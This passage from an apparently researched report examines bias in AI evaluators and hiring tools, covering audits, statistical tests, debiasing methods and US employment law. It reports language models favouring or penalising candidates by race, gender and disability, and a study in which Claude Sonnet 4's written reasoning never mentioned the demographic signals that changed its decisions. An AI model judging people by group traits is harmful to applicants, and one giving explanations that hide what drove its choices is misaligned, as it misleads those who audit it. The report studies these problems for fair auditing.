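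People from different groups can also label the same material differently. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three groups of Americans rate the same online comments: those who identified as African American, as LGBTQ and as neither. The raters' identity significantly affected how toxic they found comments that mentioned these identities. A developer who hires raters from only one group will therefore build that group's view into the evaluator, though the result doesn't show which group was right. The same problem arises when a few enthusiasts supply the ratings for an aesthetic scorer.

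#### Audits by users

Some developers invite people outside the company to look for faults. In 2021, Twitter ran a "bias bounty", a competition to find harmful biases in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures. OpenAI later held a feedback contest for ChatGPT. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these schemes and gives an example of what users can add. Disabled people who reviewed generated images for Mack and colleagues objected that the images mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users, and as sad, lonely and inactive.

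To learn how to support such audits, Deng and colleagues first asked 11 people to look for harmful biases in an image generator. Most didn't draw on their own identity or experience until the researchers told them to. The exception was a participant who found it easier to spot biases in pictures of familiar occupations and activities. A company that recruits diverse testers may therefore gain little unless it asks them to draw on their identity and experience.

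The researchers then had 45 people audit the image generator Stable Diffusion for three weeks, using software that helped them compare images and discuss their findings. Industry developers who saw the reports found them useful. The study did not count how many of these faults experts would have found, so it shows that users can contribute but not how much they add. Bias bounties have the same limitation, because they record only the faults that people report and nobody knows how many are missed.

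Users can also stop checking a system's results when it seems competent. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 21 people compared two search engines. One mostly matched keywords, while the other used a neural network and gave noticeably better results for a query such as "famous doctor". Participants raised concerns about fairness and about wider effects of rankings that standard measures of relevance would miss. But the researchers had also manipulated one ranking, and manipulations went undetected because participants trusted the better system. This resembles the way reviewers go along with a biased hiring tool. The workshops were small and recruited people on a university campus, so they can't show how common the problem is.

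#### What a crowd thinks is worth checking

Reviewers' own stereotypes can affect which faults they report. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They kept cases in which the groups made significantly different choices. In one, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. They then showed 500 US adults pairs from a set of 306 cases and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices in total.

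Two participants who saw the same pair picked the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Agreement would be about this low if participants split 62 to 38 on a typical pair. A single reviewer's priorities are therefore a poor guide to anyone else's. Over thousands of choices, though, participants as a group gave 36 cases clearly higher priority than average and 34 clearly lower.

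Participants' written explanations suggest why some biases escaped attention. Several people accepted a difference as realistic because it matched a stereotype, such as the belief that men are less involved with children. Others objected to a case because it contradicted one. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because they believed women are more attentive to children. In a case about a stranger at the door, one person objected that the model portrayed women as fearful, while another thought the portrayal was realistic.

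Cases about gender received the lowest priority, even when every member of a group made the same choice. The name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306. Cases with larger gaps between groups received higher priority only when the groups differed in political views. For race and gender, the size of the gap had almost no relation to priority, so a crowd's ranking is a poor substitute for measuring the size of a bias.

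This audit doesn't test whether people can spot a bias, because the researchers told participants that the groups differed. Participants also had to choose between two cases, so a low rank doesn't mean they considered a case harmless. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording dissenting views alongside the overall ranking and including people from the groups concerned. Both suggestions make sense when only a few reviewers recognise a stereotype that most people find believable.

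#### What developers say about diverse teams

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, collected the experiences of 25 people on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included sign-language translation and facial recognition. Participants credited diverse teams with recognising more kinds of bias, showing more empathy for users, addressing discrimination, making fairer decisions, solving complex problems and guarding against bias in general.

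The interviews are most useful for their specific examples. One participant described how a deaf colleague led the team to rethink the design of a system's interactions, so that accessibility was no longer a side issue. Others recalled that teams with both men and women noticed when an algorithm treated men's experience as the default. These accounts plausibly explain how diversity could help. The deaf colleague knew relevant things that the others didn't, which could be valuable even if the colleague had as many biases as anyone else.

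However, the interviews only record what participants reported. The researchers did not compare the bias in systems built by more and less diverse teams, and participants may remember the times a colleague's background helped more easily than the times it made no difference. The researchers chose projects partly by availability and recruited some participants through their colleagues' recommendations. Of the 25 participants, 20 were White, one was Black and two had a disability, so the accounts of how minorities contribute came largely from people outside those minorities.

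Researchers could test this better by planting known faults in an evaluator, randomly assigning people to mixed or uniform teams, and counting how many faults each team finds. They could also give some uniform teams a short briefing from the people affected, to show how much of any advantage comes from having those people on the team and how much comes from information they could pass on.

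## How can a biased evaluator be tested, and what reduces the bias?

No single test can show that an evaluator is unbiased, because each one misses some kinds of bias. An auditor can first examine the labels, then compare selection rates, run matched-pair tests, check how the people selected turned out, and test the evaluator under strong selection. The remedies with the best measured results are choosing a better label and editing a language model's internal features. Hiding names and telling a model to be fair are easier but less reliable.

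### Trace the labels

Before anyone runs the model, an auditor can ask what it learned to predict, whose judgements produced that label, and whose outcomes are missing. If there is a second measure of the quality the score is meant to reflect, the auditor can also compare the two, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' illness.

Tracing the labels shows where a bias could enter, but not how large it is. An evaluator trained on sound labels can still cause harm if it relies on proxies or if its training data has few examples of some groups. A language-model judge has no single label to trace, so an auditor has to test its outputs.

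### Compare selection rates for each decision

The auditor next calculates the impact ratio and z for each job separately, because grouping similar jobs can hide a gap almost as much as pooling all jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped pymetrics positions by occupation, the only ratios below 0.8 were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, both in architecture and engineering.

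Testing jobs one at a time leaves fewer applicants in each test. Suppose a model recommends 50% of one group and 38% of another, an impact ratio of 0.76. With 100 people in each group, the pooled rate is 0.44 and

$$z = \frac{0.50-0.38}{\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 1.7$$

which falls short of 1.96. With 400 people in each group, z is about 3.4. Four times as many people double z, because the denominator shrinks with the square root of the sample.

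In practice the observed rates also vary by chance. If 50% and 38% are the true rates, an audit has these chances of finding both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap:

| People per group | z at exactly 50% and 38% | Chance of finding adverse impact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 400 | 3.4 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 92% |

With 100 people per group, the audit would miss the problem more than half the time. With 400 per group, the gap is nearly always significant, but the observed ratio is still 0.8 or higher about a quarter of the time. Bommasani and colleagues included positions with as few as 30 applicants of known race. With 15 people in each of two groups, the same rates would give a z of only 0.7. Passing such a test does not show that a job is free of adverse impact.

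Selection rates can differ because the scores are biased or because the groups differ in suitability, and even a precise comparison of the rates doesn't show which. Equal rates can also hide a bias. If one group's applicants are better qualified, equal rates mean that the group was held to a higher standard.

### Run matched pairs

A matched-pair test removes differences in qualifications, but it detects only the biases the auditor thought to test for. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study that stated these attributes in candidates' profiles, found that language models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the disability penalty.

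The test should also use the employer's own prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a simple screening prompt with an instruction not to discriminate. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

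A test's result also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared résumés whose activities and interests suggested different ethnic backgrounds. When nine open models had to choose a winner, candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to have an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

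Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious because forced choices depended heavily on which résumé came first and how complete it looked. The figure is a poor measure of how much a model would penalise someone in ordinary scoring, but ties can hide a slight preference that would matter if an employer had to rank the candidates. Allowing ties also doesn't always remove the gap. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models selected White software engineers more often than equally qualified Black ones when allowed to abstain, but not when forced to choose. An auditor should therefore use the same format as the employer.

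Reading a model's explanations cannot replace the test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

A model can also represent groups differently without treating them differently in a particular test. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an internal direction associated with expertise. Pushing a model's activations along this direction changed how often the model hired people, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. An internal difference like this is a reason to repeat the test with other prompts, but it isn't evidence of biased decisions.

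### Compare how the people selected turned out

An auditor can next use the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker introduced in 1957. If the people selected from one group do better than the others selected, that group may have faced a higher bar. The auditor doesn't need to know everything the employer knew about each applicant. Arbuzov cites an example from investing, where, among the start-ups that a male investor showed interest in, those led by women outperformed those led by men.

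The test works best for people who only just cleared the bar. The earlier formula for the gap in quality there, 2bλ, assumes that the disfavoured group, D, and the favoured group, F, have the same average quality. If their averages μ differ, each person's expected quality lies between their unbiased score and their group's average, with a weight of λ, the reliability, on the score. At a bar of τ, the unbiased scores are τ + b for D and τ − b for F, so the gap is

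$$\left[\lambda(\tau+b)+(1-\lambda)\mu_D\right]-\left[\lambda(\tau-b)+(1-\lambda)\mu_F\right] = 2b\lambda+(1-\lambda)(\mu_D-\mu_F)$$

If b is 3 points, reliability is 0.6 and the groups have equal averages, members of D at the bar are 3.6 points better than members of F at the bar. If D's average is instead 9 points lower than F's, the second term is −3.6 and the gap disappears, although the bias is unchanged. The outcome test can therefore miss a bias when the groups differ in average quality.

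Another problem is that auditors often have only the average outcome of everyone selected. The average includes people far above the bar, whose results don't show where the bar was, so two groups held to the same bar can have different averages. Economists call this infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%.

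The average can also hide a double standard. Take these invented applicants:

| Chance of doing the job well | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 0 | 40 |
| 55% | 50 | 40 |

The employer hires everyone in A but rejects members of B whose chance of doing well is below 60%. On average, 72.5% of those hired from A do well, compared with 70% of those from B. The outcome test suggests that the employer was too lenient towards B, although it was stricter with B than with A.

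Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test could mislead in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates the bar applied to each group and the spread of risk within that group. Gaebler and Goel object that such estimates depend on the exact form of the statistical model.

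Gaebler and Goel propose comparing both groups' selection rates and the success rates of those selected. A group with a lower selection rate and a higher success rate probably faced a stricter standard. They prove that this conclusion is correct under the main condition that the share of people who belong to the group only rises or only falls as the estimated chance of success rises. This condition held approximately in their data on lending, law-school applicants, criminal defendants and police stops.

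The combined test can fail when one group's chances of success are more spread out than the other's. In their counter-example, the same bar for both groups approves 50% of the first and 38% of the second. Borrowers in the second group repay 67% of the time, compared with 62% in the first, so the test wrongly reports a double standard. The test can also miss a real double standard, as it would in the invented hiring case, where B had a lower selection rate but not a higher success rate.

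An auditor of a learned evaluator can usually get the scores, which is an advantage over a researcher studying police stops. The auditor can then compare people who scored just above the cutoff, without including strong candidates in the average. But few people may have scored that close to the cutoff, and supervisors' ratings of their work may also be biased.

### Test the scores under strong selection

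A stricter cutoff widens the gap in selection rates between groups, so an evaluator that passes at a lenient cutoff can fail at a strict one. The auditor should repeat the tests at the strictest cutoff anyone will use.

For best-of-n selection, the auditor can compare each winner with a random pick from the same candidates, as Xu did with images. Without that baseline, an unusual mix of candidates could look like a bias in the scorer. The result applies only to similar candidates. Xu found a large effect on generated faces, but it disappeared with real photographs.

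If a developer uses the evaluator's score to train or steer another model, the auditor also has to run that process and inspect the outputs. Optimisation can produce outputs that no fixed test set contains, such as the sexualised images that came from prompts about everyday activities.

### Hide names and attributes

Removing names stops a model from reacting to them but often leaves other clues to a person's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 anonymised résumés designed for jobs in Singapore. Models then inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 means no mistakes.

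Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity in that study, but deleting them as well would not reliably hide it. When Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language, their models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. The models were always right when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were subtle.

The two studies differ on how much these clues affect hiring. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found that any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. One possible reason is that Tan and colleagues measured how often each group reached the top score for a job, so losing one point counted as much as losing 30. They also varied languages, which a model might treat as a skill.

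To remove every clue to the hidden attributes, an employer would have to delete whole sections of a résumé, including volunteering or community work that could be relevant to the job. The employer also needs to keep a record of those attributes, because an auditor can't compare groups without them.

### Choose a better label

Changing the label, which is what the model is trained to predict, can remove a bias at its source. HealthExec, a trade publication, reports that Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the health-care model's bias by 84% by retraining it to predict a combination of health and cost. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers measured improvement by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same risk score.

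The estimate that Black patients' share of the extra help would rise to 46.5% comes from a different calculation. In it, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This applies the logic of the outcome test at the cutoff.

The remedy worked so well partly because the health system already had records of illness. An employer may have no comparable measure of good work, and collecting one takes time. Usually only the developer can change the label, because an employer that buys a finished model gets it already trained.

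### Reweight the training data

If the label is biased and no better one exists, a developer can give some training examples more weight than others. In the earlier proxy example, panels chose 100 of the 200 qualified people in group A and 50 of the 200 in group B. A model trained on those choices gave qualified people a score of 0.45 if they had an irrelevant feature more common in A, and 0.30 if they didn't.

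Reweighting makes group and label unrelated in the training data. The panels chose 37.5% of all qualified people, and at that rate they would have chosen 75 from each group. Each person chosen from A therefore gets a weight of 0.75, and each person chosen from B gets 1.5. The weights for those not chosen are 1.25 for A and 0.83 for B. A model trained on the weighted data gives every qualified person a score of 0.375, and the feature no longer affects the score.

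Reweighting this way depends on knowing who was qualified. If the developer calculates the weights from all 1,000 applicants, the scores become 0.40 and 0.36, and a cutoff between them would still sort people by the feature. Reweighting also assumes that both groups deserve the same selection rate, and it can't show which members of B the panels wrongly rejected. Few studies seem to have measured its effect in real hiring.

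### Constrain the model in training

Training with a fairness constraint minimizes errors while keeping some measure of equality within a limit, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. pymetrics said it used a simpler version, checking each trained model against the four-fifths rule and retraining it until it passed.

A fairness constraint usually lowers a model's accuracy on data like its training data, but that result can be misleading if the data are skewed. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) trained models on artificial data in which one group was under-represented. The constrained model was 1% less accurate on test data with the same skew and 3% more accurate on balanced data.

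A model can pass the impact-ratio check on its training data and still fail it among real applicants. Suppose a model recommends 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups. If half of each group in the training data is suitable, it recommends 50% of each and the impact ratio is 1. If 60% of actual applicants from one group are suitable but only 30% from the other, it recommends 56% and 38%, a ratio of 0.68, although its error rates are still equal across the groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that error rates that are equal in training stay exactly equal if only the groups' base rates change.

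Error rates that were equal across groups in testing can also become unequal when applicants behave differently from the people in the test data, or when a trait becomes a stronger proxy for group membership. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) warns that a model can satisfy a definition of fairness in training and severely violate it on new data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) suggests checking whether the relationship between group and label in a small sample of new data differs from that in the training data, and adjusting the training if it does.

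A biased model can also pass by chance. If the true selection rates are 50% and 38% and the test covers 100 people per group, the observed ratio of the rates would reach the passing mark of 0.8 about 38% of the time. If a developer retrains after each failure and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of three such models passes is 76%. The chance would be lower if the models were tested on the same people, because the results would not be fully independent. Checking the final model on people whose data was not used to choose it avoids the added risk from repeated attempts.

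Any of these could explain why some pymetrics models had an adverse impact, but Bommasani and colleagues could not establish the cause. An earlier audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), could not have settled the question either. Its main aim was to check whether the company's code applied the four-fifths rule as described, according to *Algorithm Audits*, a summary of the project.

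### Tell the model to be fair

Adding an instruction against bias to a prompt takes almost no effort and works well in simple tests. But Karvonen and Marks tried four versions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and each failed to prevent bias in some realistic settings. With Meta's company description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the description's language about diversity made little difference.

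Asking these commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. These models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. An employer would have to test its exact prompt to find out.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models for reasoning made them up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, and that neither these requests nor appeals to diversity consistently reduced bias. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale increased disparities in some models and settings.

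In Eightfold's comparison, Anzenberg and colleagues told the language models not to judge candidates on race or gender. GPT-4o's impact ratio for gender was 0.997, but its lowest ratio for race was 0.774, so an audit of gender alone would have missed the racial gap. The gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignored the instruction, because the candidates had different qualifications.

### Edit the model's internal features

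A more direct approach is to change how the model represents a person's group. At each layer, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about people from two groups, such as those with names associated with Black and White Americans. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave a direction that represents race. They found a direction for gender the same way, then moved every input to the midpoint along both:

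$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(\langle v,u_d\rangle - m_d\right)u_d$$

Here v is the list of activations, u is a direction of length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the input's position along that direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If White candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate's position to 2. It leaves other information largely unchanged.

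In the four open models the researchers tested, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced a bias that arose when anonymised résumés mentioned a historically Black college, even though they had found the directions without using colleges. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points.

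This is strong evidence that the edit can outperform instructions, but the study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its real résumés all came from information technology. It did not test whether the edited models chose better workers. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which employers don't have when they use a commercial model through its public interface.

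Later results are less consistent. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) removed information associated with users' display names from text profiles on question-and-answer sites. The model had correctly identified positive cases more often for some groups than for others. On Stack Overflow, the method cut this gap from 4.5 to 1.5 points, while accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.0%. On another site, a simpler version of the method increased the gap from 6.0 to 7.3 points.

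*BiasReducer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, but edits only the weights w that turn activations into a score:

$$w' = w - t\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

C is the direction in which activations vary with an unwanted attribute, and t sets the strength of the edit. When t is 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. If good answers also differ from bad ones along C, the edit removes some useful information.

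After any such edit, an auditor needs to repeat the tests for other groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

### Draw lots among near-equals

When candidates' scores are almost the same, an employer can choose among them at random. Part of the top candidate's lead is usually luck. Arbuzov gives the average amount by which the highest of N scores overestimates that candidate as

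$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\;m_N$$

where V is the variance of the scoring errors, λ is the reliability and m is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten candidates, errors with a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.5, the winner's score is about 5.4 points too high. A candidate a few points behind may be just as good.

Research funders use partial lotteries, which accept the best proposals outright and draw lots among those near the cutoff. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013, followed by the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. Supporters argue that lotteries save time and reduce the effect of reviewer bias.

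A lottery doesn't necessarily reduce the total harm from a consistent bias. Suppose a group has ten applicants at every whole-number score, and an evaluator takes 2 points off each of them. If everyone who scores at least 70 gets a place, the 20 people who deserved 70 or 71 lose theirs. If scores from 65 to 74 instead give a 50% chance of a place and higher scores guarantee one, the 20 people who deserved 75 or 76 have only a 50% chance, and the 20 who deserved 65 or 66 lose the 50% chance they should have had. The group still loses 20 places on average, but the loss is spread over 40 people instead of 20.

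The lottery helps people more when they apply to several employers that use the same evaluator. If four employers each required a score of 70, all four would reject someone who scored 67. With separate lotteries, the chance of being rejected by all four is about 6%. But someone who scored 74 is no longer guaranteed a place. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends this kind of trade-off as fair, arguing that everyone with a claim to a scarce opportunity should have some chance of getting it.

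In a partial lottery, an applicant's chance of selection can jump at the score cutoffs. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) tested existing designs on real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder, and found that changing one review by a single point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. The paper proposes making the chance rise gradually with the score, so that a small scoring error has only a small effect.

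## What does the law require of automated selection?

As of December 2026, US law still bans hiring tools that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, but the federal government has stopped enforcing the ban when the harm is unintended. Applicants can still sue, though the leading case, against the software company Workday, has not reached trial. New York City makes employers publish bias audits of some tools. The European Union has more detailed rules for hiring systems but has postponed them until December 2027.

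### Disparate impact in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can be liable for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of one of these traits. An employer can also be liable for disparate impact, when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others, even if nobody intended that effect. Disparate impact matters more for learned evaluators, because a model can penalise a group through proxies that its developer never noticed.

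The Supreme Court adopted the disparate-impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, and a case now goes through three steps. In June 2026 the Justice Department proposed a much narrower reading of each step, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

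| Step | What Title VII requires | The Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | The applicant must show, from the first complaint onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap, not outside factors |
| 2 | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose |
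| 3 | The applicant shows that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The applicant needs specific evidence that such an alternative exists and works as well |

The second step matters most for a learned evaluator. A model trained to predict "was hired" reproduces past recruiters' choices, so an employer could struggle to show that the model's scores relate to job performance. Under the Justice Department's reading, almost any screening model built for a sensible purpose would pass.

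Title VII also limits how an employer can fix a gap. Since 1991 it has banned adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, even to make selection rates match. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court allowed employers to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Changing the label a model is trained to predict, before anyone uses the model, therefore seems legally safer than overriding its results afterwards.

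### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from civil rights enforcement. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and stopped funding state agencies' work on similar ones. The EEOC's June 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI hiring tools can contain inherent biases.

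The Justice Department's opinion, which the EEOC had requested, came the same month. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. In its view, even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance.

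This argument has some force for hiring algorithms. A vendor that retrains a model until it passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics said it did, is choosing between models partly by their racial results. But an employer can also respond to a low impact ratio by checking whether the score predicts good work. If it doesn't, replacing the score helps both the employer and the applicants, and nobody has to aim for a particular racial mix.

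The opinion did not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green point out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that no court had adopted its reading when they wrote. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court, and many states have their own versions of the law. New York and New Jersey expanded theirs in December 2025.

The guidelines are close to repeal. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. By October, the EEOC's plan to rescind them had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but it appears not to have issued the rule by early December.

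Employers face conflicting incentives. Testing for disparities can reveal a problem that an applicant could sue over, and fixing it the wrong way could now prompt a claim of intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could complicate decisions about whether to keep testing.

### Mobley v. Workday

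Anti-discrimination law was written for employers, but vendors build most screening tools. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023, alleging that companies using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Other applicants have since joined him. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

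Title VII applies to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. In July 2024 she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the company did not find workers for employers. She accepted that it could be their agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet for sorting applicants would not be an agent. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case became mainly about disparate impact.

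The age claim has advanced furthest. It relies on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Justice Department's opinion on Title VII does not address. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action, which meant applicants aged 40 and over could receive notice of the case and choose to join. She reasoned that they were ["alike in the central way that matters"](#) because all had allegedly competed on unequal terms due to Workday's recommendations.

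 People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes that passage from her order.

Workday then argued that the age law's ban on disparate impact protects employees but not applicants. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had taken that view in 2016 and 2019. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the question remains open for a later appeal.

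In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools there. HR Dive reports that one plaintiff can pursue a disability claim based on proxies, as she alleges that the software screened her out because of patterns left by medical leave and treatment.

Applicants may find it harder to get evidence than permission to sue. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A vendor can therefore test its product for bias and keep the results from the people the product scored. The applicants will need other evidence to show that the tools caused a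 disparity.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group, in nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. Workday has more than 11,500 customers.

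That argument points to a real difficulty, because the pymetrics data showed wide gaps in some positions and none in many others, so a vendor's tools may not affect all applicants alike. But if each applicant has to sue alone, few will be able to afford the statistical evidence that a disparate-impact case needs. The hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

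### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required audits since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

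The definition leaves a large gap because a tool counts only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters merely consider the score. Yet in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who made the final choice themselves mostly followed a biased tool.

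The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability, which are the basis of two of the main claims against Workday. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

If a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. This can make a tool look fairer than it is in use, because the same difference in scores between groups produces a lower impact ratio when an employer interviews only the top few.

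A second problem is that the rules let an audit pool results across positions and across employers that use the same tool. The pymetrics recommendations would have looked acceptable in such an audit, even though Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in individual positions. A job applicant can't tell from the published summary whether the tool treats people fairly for the job they're applying for.

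Few employers seem to publish audits. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool isn't covered would not post either document.

The city has done little to find out. Its enforcement agency relies mainly on complaints and received only two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State comptroller. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, Mills notes, but they are a weak deterrent if the city seldom looks for violations.

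### California, Illinois and Colorado

**California.** Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems. Employers must keep records from these systems for four years. The rules don't require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool and what it did about the results. From January 2027, many businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in hiring will also have to give notice and, in some cases, an opt-out under separate privacy rules.

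Since January 2026, Illinois law has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions. The law bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, though a model can infer group membership from many other features. The law does not require an audit.

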